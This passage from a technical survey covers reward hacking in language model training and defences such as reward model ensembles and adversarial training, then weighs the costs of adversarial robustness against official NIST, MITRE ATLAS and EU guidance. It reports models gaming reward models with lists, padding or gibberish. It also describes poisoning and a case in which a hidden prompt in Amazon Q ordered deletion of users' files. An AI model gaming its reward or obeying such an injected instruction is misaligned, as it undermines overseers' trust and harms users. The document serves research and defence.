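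The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-K selection, in which the language model writes K answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model scores far too highly. A flawed answer is among the candidates 0.4% of the time with K = 4 but 63% of the time with K = 1,000, and when one is present, the program will probably return it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

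They also proved that, for a class of selection methods that includes best-of-K, true quality has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. Typically, it rises to a peak and then falls, while the score keeps rising. Their method for finding the peak requires true quality ratings for a sample of answers.

Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more common. Developers usually limit this with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's answers move away from those of the original model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the optimal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and then rescales. An answer that the reward model overrates by 1 point therefore becomes e^(1/β) times too likely compared with an accurately scored answer, which is about 7 times for β = 0.5 and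 22,000 times for β = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this solution to show why a weak penalty can make small scoring errors so harmful.

### Ways to combine reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of combining several reward models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The penalty is the variance of the scores multiplied by a constant. The table applies these rules to three invented answers, with a constant of 0.5.

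| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.8, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bad answer that one member overrates | 6.0, 1.0, 1.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| Bad answer that every member overrates | 4.9, 5.1, 5.0, 4.8, 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.99 |

Of the first two answers, the mean ranks the bad one higher because a single very high score raises its average. The two conservative rules rank the good one higher. All three rules rank the third answer highest.

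The lowest score is meaningful only if the ensemble members use the same scale. The standard loss depends on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt would not change it. One member might then score all answers to a prompt 5 points lower than the others, and the lowest score would always be that member's. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevented this by adding a small term to the loss that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair near zero.

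WARM, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the reward models' weights instead of their scores, producing a single network that takes no more computation to run than one of the originals. Averaging weights generally works only if the networks started from the same pretrained model, so its reward models lack the diversity that comes from separate pretraining.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) compared WARM and the three score-based rules with their own form of weight averaging, which trains several copies of some layers inside one network and then merges them. Their method generally led to better answers than the others, but answer quality still peaked and then declined during training. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) saves computation in a different way, by putting three final layers on one shared network, and reports less reward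 hacking than with a single reward model. But as with classifiers built this way, the three outputs may be too similar to correct one another's errors.

### What the experiments found

Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of answers, and five smaller reward models learned from those labels. The five shared the same data and pretrained model, and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the team reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. The gold model also measured the true quality of the optimised answers.

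With best-of-K selection and K up to 12,500, the ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% when labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. Quality never declined under the two conservative rules, but with noisy labels it eventually fell when the ensemble's scores were averaged.

In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced reward hacking but did not stop it by themselves. Combining them with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. With only one reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which lowered quality significantly. An ensemble of four or five reward models was enough in most cases.

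Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from real people. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

These reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary tests. The 25 largest predicted human preferences among summaries of Reddit posts with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Their scores diverged further as reinforcement learning changed the language model.

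Ensembles were more useful when their members had different pretraining. In best-of-K selection, a larger reward model compared each selected summary with one from the unoptimised model. It scored the selected summary higher on 85.3% of prompts when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90.0% when an ensemble with different pretraining did. In reinforcement learning, quality also declined least often with the ensemble that had different pretraining.

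Even these ensembles did not prevent five kinds of reward hacking that Eisenstein and colleagues looked for:

- In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data.
- In training for good summaries, the summaries doubled in length, and the longest sequence they shared with the source text also doubled.
- In training for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

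Every member rewarded these changes. In the preference data, people liked slightly longer summaries slightly more often, and optimisation made this weak tendency very strong. Coste and colleagues may have got better results because they reversed labels at random, which does not favour any particular kind of answer, whereas human preferences can contain consistent patterns that every member learns.

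*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) also shows that an ensemble can do worse than one reward model. It tested an ensemble of three reward models with a penalty for disagreement, and used smaller models to limit the ensemble's total size. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the language model's answer to a reference answer.

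| Language model and task | Before training | One reward model | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, general instructions | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, general instructions | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

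On general instructions, training against one reward model made the answers worse, and the ensemble prevented most or all of that decline but did not clearly improve the answers. On summaries, the ensemble was worse in every case. Smaller members are probably less accurate, but larger ones did not help Pythia 1B either, so size does not fully explain the result. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single training run.

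Ono and colleagues' own method uses a single reward model. It gives less weight to an answer if a small change in the reward model's final layer would move the answer's score from one side of its group's average to the other. On Pythia 1B, this raised the preference rate to 60.0%.

### A bound on how far selection can mislead

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much an ensemble can overrate the answer it selects. They split each member's score into three parts:

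score = true quality + prompt offset + error.

The prompt offset is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it can inflate the scores of all the answers but cannot change which one scores highest. The error varies from answer to answer. Averaging largely cancels the part of the error specific to one member, but leaves the part that affects all members equally.

Let v be the variance of the averaged error. If very large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution, then

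expected overstatement of the best of K ≤ average prompt offset + √(2v log K),

where log is the natural logarithm. To see why, choose any positive number t. Under this assumption, the average of e^(t × error) is at most e^(t²v/2). The largest of the K errors cannot contribute more to such an average than all K errors together, which contribute at most K × e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

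expected largest error ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2.

The right side is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K).

The table gives the bound when K = 100, there is no prompt offset, and each member's error has a variance of 1. The value of v comes from the variance formula for averages. The last column shows the expected variance among the members' scores for one answer.

| Reward models | v | Bound on overstatement | Disagreement |
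|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 3.0 | – |
| Four with independent errors | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Four with error correlation 0.6 | 0.70 | 2.5 | 0.30 |

Four independent members halve the bound, but four correlated members lower it by only about a sixth. With a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of members would not lower it below about 2.4. More search can also cancel the benefit of an ensemble. When K rises from 100 to 10,000, the bound for the four correlated members increases to 3.6, above the bound for one reward model at K = 100.

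The actual overstatement is usually smaller than the bound, because the answer with the highest score may not have the largest error. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

The correlated ensemble has the higher bound but the lower disagreement, and we cannot detect its members' shared error from the scores alone. If four reward models all score an answer 7, its true quality might be 7, or it might be 4 with every model scoring it 3 points too high.

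The bound applies most directly to best-of-K selection from a fixed language model. It can also cover a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the same limits each time the search adapts. Reinforcement learning may violate this condition by moving the language model towards answers that the reward models score very inaccurately.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in which an ensemble averages the scores of n reward models, each produced independently by the same training process. If the errors of that process average out to zero for every answer, then as n grows, the true quality of a perfectly optimised language model approaches what it would reach with a perfect reward model. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many reward models.

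If the process has a consistent bias, the language model instead approaches the result of training on the biased average. This is consistent with the reward hacking that remained in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles.

### Training a reward model on attacks

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe an adversarial training method called Adv-RM, in which an attacking language model learns to write bad answers that get high scores. A second reward model helps to identify which answers are probably bad:

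1. The attacking model writes an answer to a prompt, and both reward models score it.
2. If the target reward model scores it above the average for ordinary answers, the attacking model earns the target's score minus several times the second model's score. Otherwise it earns much less.
3. The program keeps high-scoring answers on which this weighted gap is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its normal level.
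4. It pairs each one with an ordinary answer and labels the ordinary answer as better.
5. It adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trains a new reward model from scratch.

The process then repeats with the new reward model as the target. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

Nobody has to label the new pairs, because the method assumes that a large gap indicates a bad answer. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption with a gold reward model. For ordinary answers, the gap had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05), but for the attacking model's answers the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore informative mainly when it is extreme, which may partly explain why penalising all disagreement during training does not reliably help.

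The attacks exposed errors in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human raters agreed that the attacking model's answer was worse in 79% to 100% of pairs, depending on the reward model.

Adversarial training delayed reward hacking. With Adv-RM, the language model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary reward model. Training was also more stable than with the mean of an ensemble or a penalty for disagreement. Peak quality improved only slightly in a controlled test, so the main benefit was a lower chance of training going wrong. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse, probably because the attacks were too similar.

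Adv-RM can correct an error that averaging would only dilute, such as the score of 6.0 in the earlier example. But, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, it can find an error only if the second reward model does not share it. If both models overrate long answers, a long answer does not make their scores diverge, so the attacking model gets no extra reward for writing one.

The choice of the second reward model therefore matters a lot. In the controlled test, the two models differed only in the order of their training data, so they probably shared many errors. In the attack on a 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, the second model was a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Comparing models like these could reveal errors that every fine-tuned copy of the Skywork model would share and that an ensemble of those copies would not correct. It would still miss errors common to both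 companies' models.

### Checks from outside the ensemble

Finding errors that the reward models share requires information from outside those models. The clearest source is an exact test, such as running a program on inputs with known outputs or comparing an answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. An exact test is not trained on human preferences, so it does not favour long answers or lists.

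Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles of reward models on 120 school mathematics problems with known solutions and 32 candidate answers each. Selecting by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems. On another 26.7%, at least one candidate was correct but the ensemble selected a wrong one. The five-model ensemble selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single members did on average, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 5.8 points. None of the five alternatives to the plain mean, including the lowest score and a penalty for disagreement, was measurably better. The language model that wrote the candidates was correct on only 3% of attempts, so the test could easily have missed a small difference.

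Another learned evaluator is a weaker check because it may have the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues first measured quality with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. They found more reward hacking when they used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. Even evaluators from different families can be unreliable. Afrin and Shihab compared two and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

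A program can pass a fixed set of exact tests by recognising their inputs and printing the expected outputs, without solving the general problem. Reinforcement learning can find such shortcuts if the tests supply the reward, so a developer needs to keep some tests out of training. Tests can also be too hard to be useful. In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, the language model passed none of the programming tests, so the results could not show which of its answers were better.

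No exact test exists for the quality of an essay or of advice, so people have to judge a sample of the answers. The sample should include answers from the optimised language model, because reward models that look equally accurate on ordinary answers can differ sharply on optimised ones. Human ratings are expensive, and Bukharin and colleagues warn that raters can easily miss small problems. But even a limited number of ratings, collected at several points during training, can help a developer notice when quality starts to fall while the reward model's score is still rising.

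## Costs, official guidance and the choice of technique

Whether a better robustness score lowers an organisation's losses depends on how often attackers try, how much harm a successful attack does and what the defence costs.

### From a robustness score to a lower risk

Consider an invented classifier. The standard version gets 5% of normal inputs and 90% of attacks wrong, and a hardened version gets 12% and 40% wrong. Let p be the share of inputs that come from attackers, and let c be the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Hardening reduces total losses if

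c × p × (0.90 − 0.40) > (1 − p) × (0.12 − 0.05).

If all errors cost the same, attacks must make up more than about 12% of inputs. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, about 0.14% is enough. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, the same change lowers the threshold from about 7% to about 0.08%.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) use a simpler version in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They assume that every attack on a standard model succeeds and that a robust model is equally accurate on normal and attacked inputs. With equal costs, a developer should then give up at most A × p of accuracy, where A is the standard model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. If A is 95% and p is 1%, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to justify using it.

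The next table gives the yearly dollar cost of errors and successful attacks for the invented classifier. The classifier receives a million inputs a year, of which 5,000 are attacks. An ordinary error costs $1 and a successful attack costs $100.

| Measures | Ordinary errors | Successful attacks | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 49,750 | 4,500 | $499,750 |
| Hardened model | 119,400 | 2,000 | $319,400 |
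| Standard model, 70% of attacks blocked beforehand | 49,750 | 1,350 | $184,750 |
| Hardened model, 70% of attacks blocked beforehand | 119,400 | 600 | $179,400 |

Hardening alone saves about $180,000 a year, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that. But a sign-up check that stops 70% of attackers saves more, and with that check in place, hardening saves only another $5,350. The 70% is invented too, and a real check would also turn away some customers.

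The saving also depends on the quality of the robustness test. If a weak test finds that attacks beat the hardened model 40% of the time, but an adaptive attack beats it 80% of the time, the hardened model's yearly loss rises to $519,400. That is more than the standard model's loss, so a company that relied on the weaker test would have been better off without hardening.

### Training, running and maintenance

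Adversarial training requires extra computation mainly during training, while an ensemble also requires it for every prediction. The table gives approximate computation relative to one ordinary network of the same size.

| Technique | Training | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, seven to ten attack steps | 8 to 11 | 1 |
| Ensemble of five full networks | 5 | 5 |
| Vote across 50 slices of the training data | 1 | 50 |
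| Randomised smoothing, 100 noisy copies | 1 | 100 |

Suppose ordinary training costs $10,000 and each prediction costs a tenth of a cent. Seven-step adversarial training then costs $30,000 more than training an ensemble of five models, but saves 0.4 cents per prediction, so it becomes cheaper after 7.5 million predictions. This comparison matters only when either technique would work, which is unusual because an ordinary ensemble gives little protection against an attacker who knows its members.

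For the invented classifier, an ensemble of five that lowered the ordinary error rate from 5% to 4% would save $9,950 a year but need four million extra model runs. Ignoring training costs, the ensemble saves money overall only if each extra run costs less than a quarter of a cent.

Raff and colleagues give much higher training costs. They estimate that an ordinary model costs up to $100,000 to train, and that a robust one can easily need 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. The attack steps alone do not explain a factor of 100, which is plausible only if the developer also needs a larger network, far more data or many trial runs. Fine-tuning an existing language model can take much less computation. SecPO, for example, took 18 hours on 16 processors.

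Both techniques also need maintenance. Developers of adversarially trained models have to repeat the training as attackers find new methods. An ensemble's operator has to update several models and measure their joint errors again after each change, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more errors. Regular retraining may cause attacks prepared against the old model to fail, but adversarial examples often transfer between models, so many old attacks may still work.

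### Other uses of the same money

A single larger network is often as accurate as an ensemble on images. The main alternatives for defending against attackers are access limits, input checks and human review.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, recommends limiting how many requests each user, device or account can send. The limit has to be low, because recent attacks that use only a model's outputs typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A quota of several thousand a day would hardly slow them. Hiding the model's confidence scores makes these attacks harder but does not prevent them, because some need only the final label. Limits also fail against an attacker who has a copy of the model or spreads requests over many accounts.

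Access limits and hardening work better together than either does alone. If each attack on the hardened classifier succeeds 40% of the time, an attacker with five independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The same attacker would almost always succeed against the standard model, so the advantage of hardening shrinks from 50 percentage points with one attempt to 8 with five. Limiting the number of attempts preserves more of that advantage.

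Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Florian Tramèr that automatically detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, is as hard as classifying them correctly. Checks that ignore the content of the input avoid this problem. For instance, a bank can accept voice commands only from a registered telephone, so an attacker has to get past the telephone check as well as fool the model.

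Some evidence from practice supports human review. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that combined several models and sent uncertain cases to analysts. Researchers examined 4,600 of these cases and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, and none had computed a gradient, so adversarial training against faint pixel changes might have done little to stop them. The study covered only the uncertain cases, which excluded pages that had fooled the detector completely.

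Reviewing a random sample is also a cheap way to estimate p before buying a robust model. If reviewers check about 2,140 random inputs and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.14% of inputs. At a cost ratio of 100, hardening the invented classifier would then not be worth the cost. This assumes that reviewers recognise attacks and that attackers do not become more active later.

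### Who needs a robust model

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations do not need robust models. An attacker with full knowledge of a model has usually broken into the company's systems already, and probably has easier ways to cause harm. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could alter the medical record instead of building an adversarial scan. Attackers with partial knowledge succeed less often. In one realistic test that the survey cites, they succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

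They recommend differential privacy to address leaks of training data. For poisoning, they suggest digitally signing each training example and its label, which would reveal any later change.

A review of eight reported attacks concluded that measures outside machine learning would have been enough in most of them. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million. In-person registration would have made this much harder. The clearest exception was Cylance, an antivirus product whose detector accepted malware after researchers added text copied from its list of trusted programs. Anyone could install the product at home and study it, so access limits could not help, and a more robust model was one of the few remedies.

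Later evidence weakens part of this argument. The survey puts the probability of poisoning close to zero, but Souly and colleagues later needed only 250 documents to plant a trigger in a language model. Anyone can publish documents on the web, and a signature added after collection does not help if the document was already malicious. By July 2026, MITRE ATLAS rated the publication of poisoned models and poisoned agent tools as "realized", its label for methods that attackers have used in real incidents.

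The argument is weaker still for agents. An attacker needs no inside knowledge to send an email that an agent will read, and a successful injection can move money or delete files. AI agents can also design new attacks, as in *Claudini*, so attacks are becoming easier to develop. For an agent with valuable permissions, p and c may both be high enough to justify hardening.

Limiting what an agent can do may be the most effective way to protect it. If an injected instruction can make an agent pay out up to $10,000, lowering the limit to $100 cuts the largest possible loss by the same factor as making attacks succeed a hundred times less often would cut the average loss. MITRE ATLAS recommends restricting an agent's tools once it has read untrusted material, and always requiring the user's confirmation for actions with serious consequences. Because approvals slow work down, it suggests requiring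 more of them where the possible harm is greater.

One of its case studies shows how ordinary security failures and agent risks combine. An attacker obtained an access token with excessive permissions and used it to add a hidden prompt to a released version of the coding assistant Amazon Q. The prompt told the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. A properly restricted token would have stopped the attack before it reached the model.

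Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They also expect the balance to shift, because once a company has fixed its ordinary security problems, fooling the model may become the easiest attack left. The disagreement is mainly about how many organisations have already reached that point. An organisation whose agents read messages from strangers probably has, while one that uses a classifier only on internal data probably has not.

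### What official documents recommend

Vassilev and colleagues, writing for the US standards institute NIST, name adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as three defences against altered inputs that have held up under stronger attacks. Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to check every permitted alteration, but it does not yet scale to large networks. For poisoned data, their suggestions include ensembles that vote and filters that remove training examples on which an ensemble's members disagree.

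Official guidance includes several warnings. Adversarial training can make a model less fair as well as less accurate. It may become too expensive for models that combine text, images and sound, because the number of combinations to train on grows. A language model that screens another model's inputs or outputs may fail on the same cases as the model it protects. A compressed version of a model, such as one for phones, can have weaknesses that the original lacks, so developers need to test the version they will release. The NIST guidance is voluntary and does not set an acceptable level of risk.

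MITRE ATLAS has separate entries for hardening and for ensembles, both revised in July 2026. The hardening entry lists adversarial training, robust architectures, certified methods and defensive distillation, in which a network learns from another network's output probabilities. Defensive distillation does not belong on the list, since Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2016 that their attacks defeated it. The ensemble entry recommends members that are "sufficiently diverse", for example in architecture or model family, but gives no way to measure diversity. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families but had only about two effective votes. Both entries now cover only predictive models such as classifiers, and the catalogue has other entries for language models and agents.

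ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists adding adversarial examples to training data as a security control in its 2021 report *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions must state their accuracy. Developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary, developers must also take measures against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples.

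The article does not require adversarial training or an ensemble. An ensemble might count as redundancy, but it would be poor redundancy if its members failed together. A simple fallback that does not use machine learning could be better, because it is less likely to share the model's errors.

These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes.

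A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert records that one such standard, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026. It covers a company's quality management, so following it does not show that a model can resist attacks.

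The draft standard for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out for public comment in May 2026. It has sections on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and criteria for passing. It states that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, and it lets developers replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure if the documentation justifies it. This flexibility is sensible given how much the defences vary, but because of it, compliance alone may reveal little about how often attacks succeed.

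### What a claim of reduced risk must report

A buyer or regulator needs six things to judge whether a technique has reduced risk. For the invented classifier, they might look like this:

- **Threat model:** outsiders can submit 100 images a day and see only the label. They may alter the images in any way that leaves their purpose intact.
- **Adaptive test:** people who knew the defence designed the attacks, and the report gives the success rate after one attempt and after 100.
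- **Clean accuracy:** the hardened model gets 88% of normal inputs right, compared with 95% for the standard model. The report also gives figures for each class or group of users, because an average can hide a large loss for one of them.
- **Error correlation:** if the system uses several models, the report states how often they are all wrong together, on normal inputs and under attack.
- **Cost:** this includes training, each prediction, delays, retraining and the time of human reviewers.
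- **Remaining risk:** the report estimates the yearly loss that the defence leaves, with a range.

The range can be wide even when the test is sound. If the 40% success rate comes from 200 attacks, the true rate could plausibly be from 33% to 47%. The hardened classifier's expected yearly loss would be between about $285,000 and $353,000, not counting uncertainty about how many attacks will arrive.
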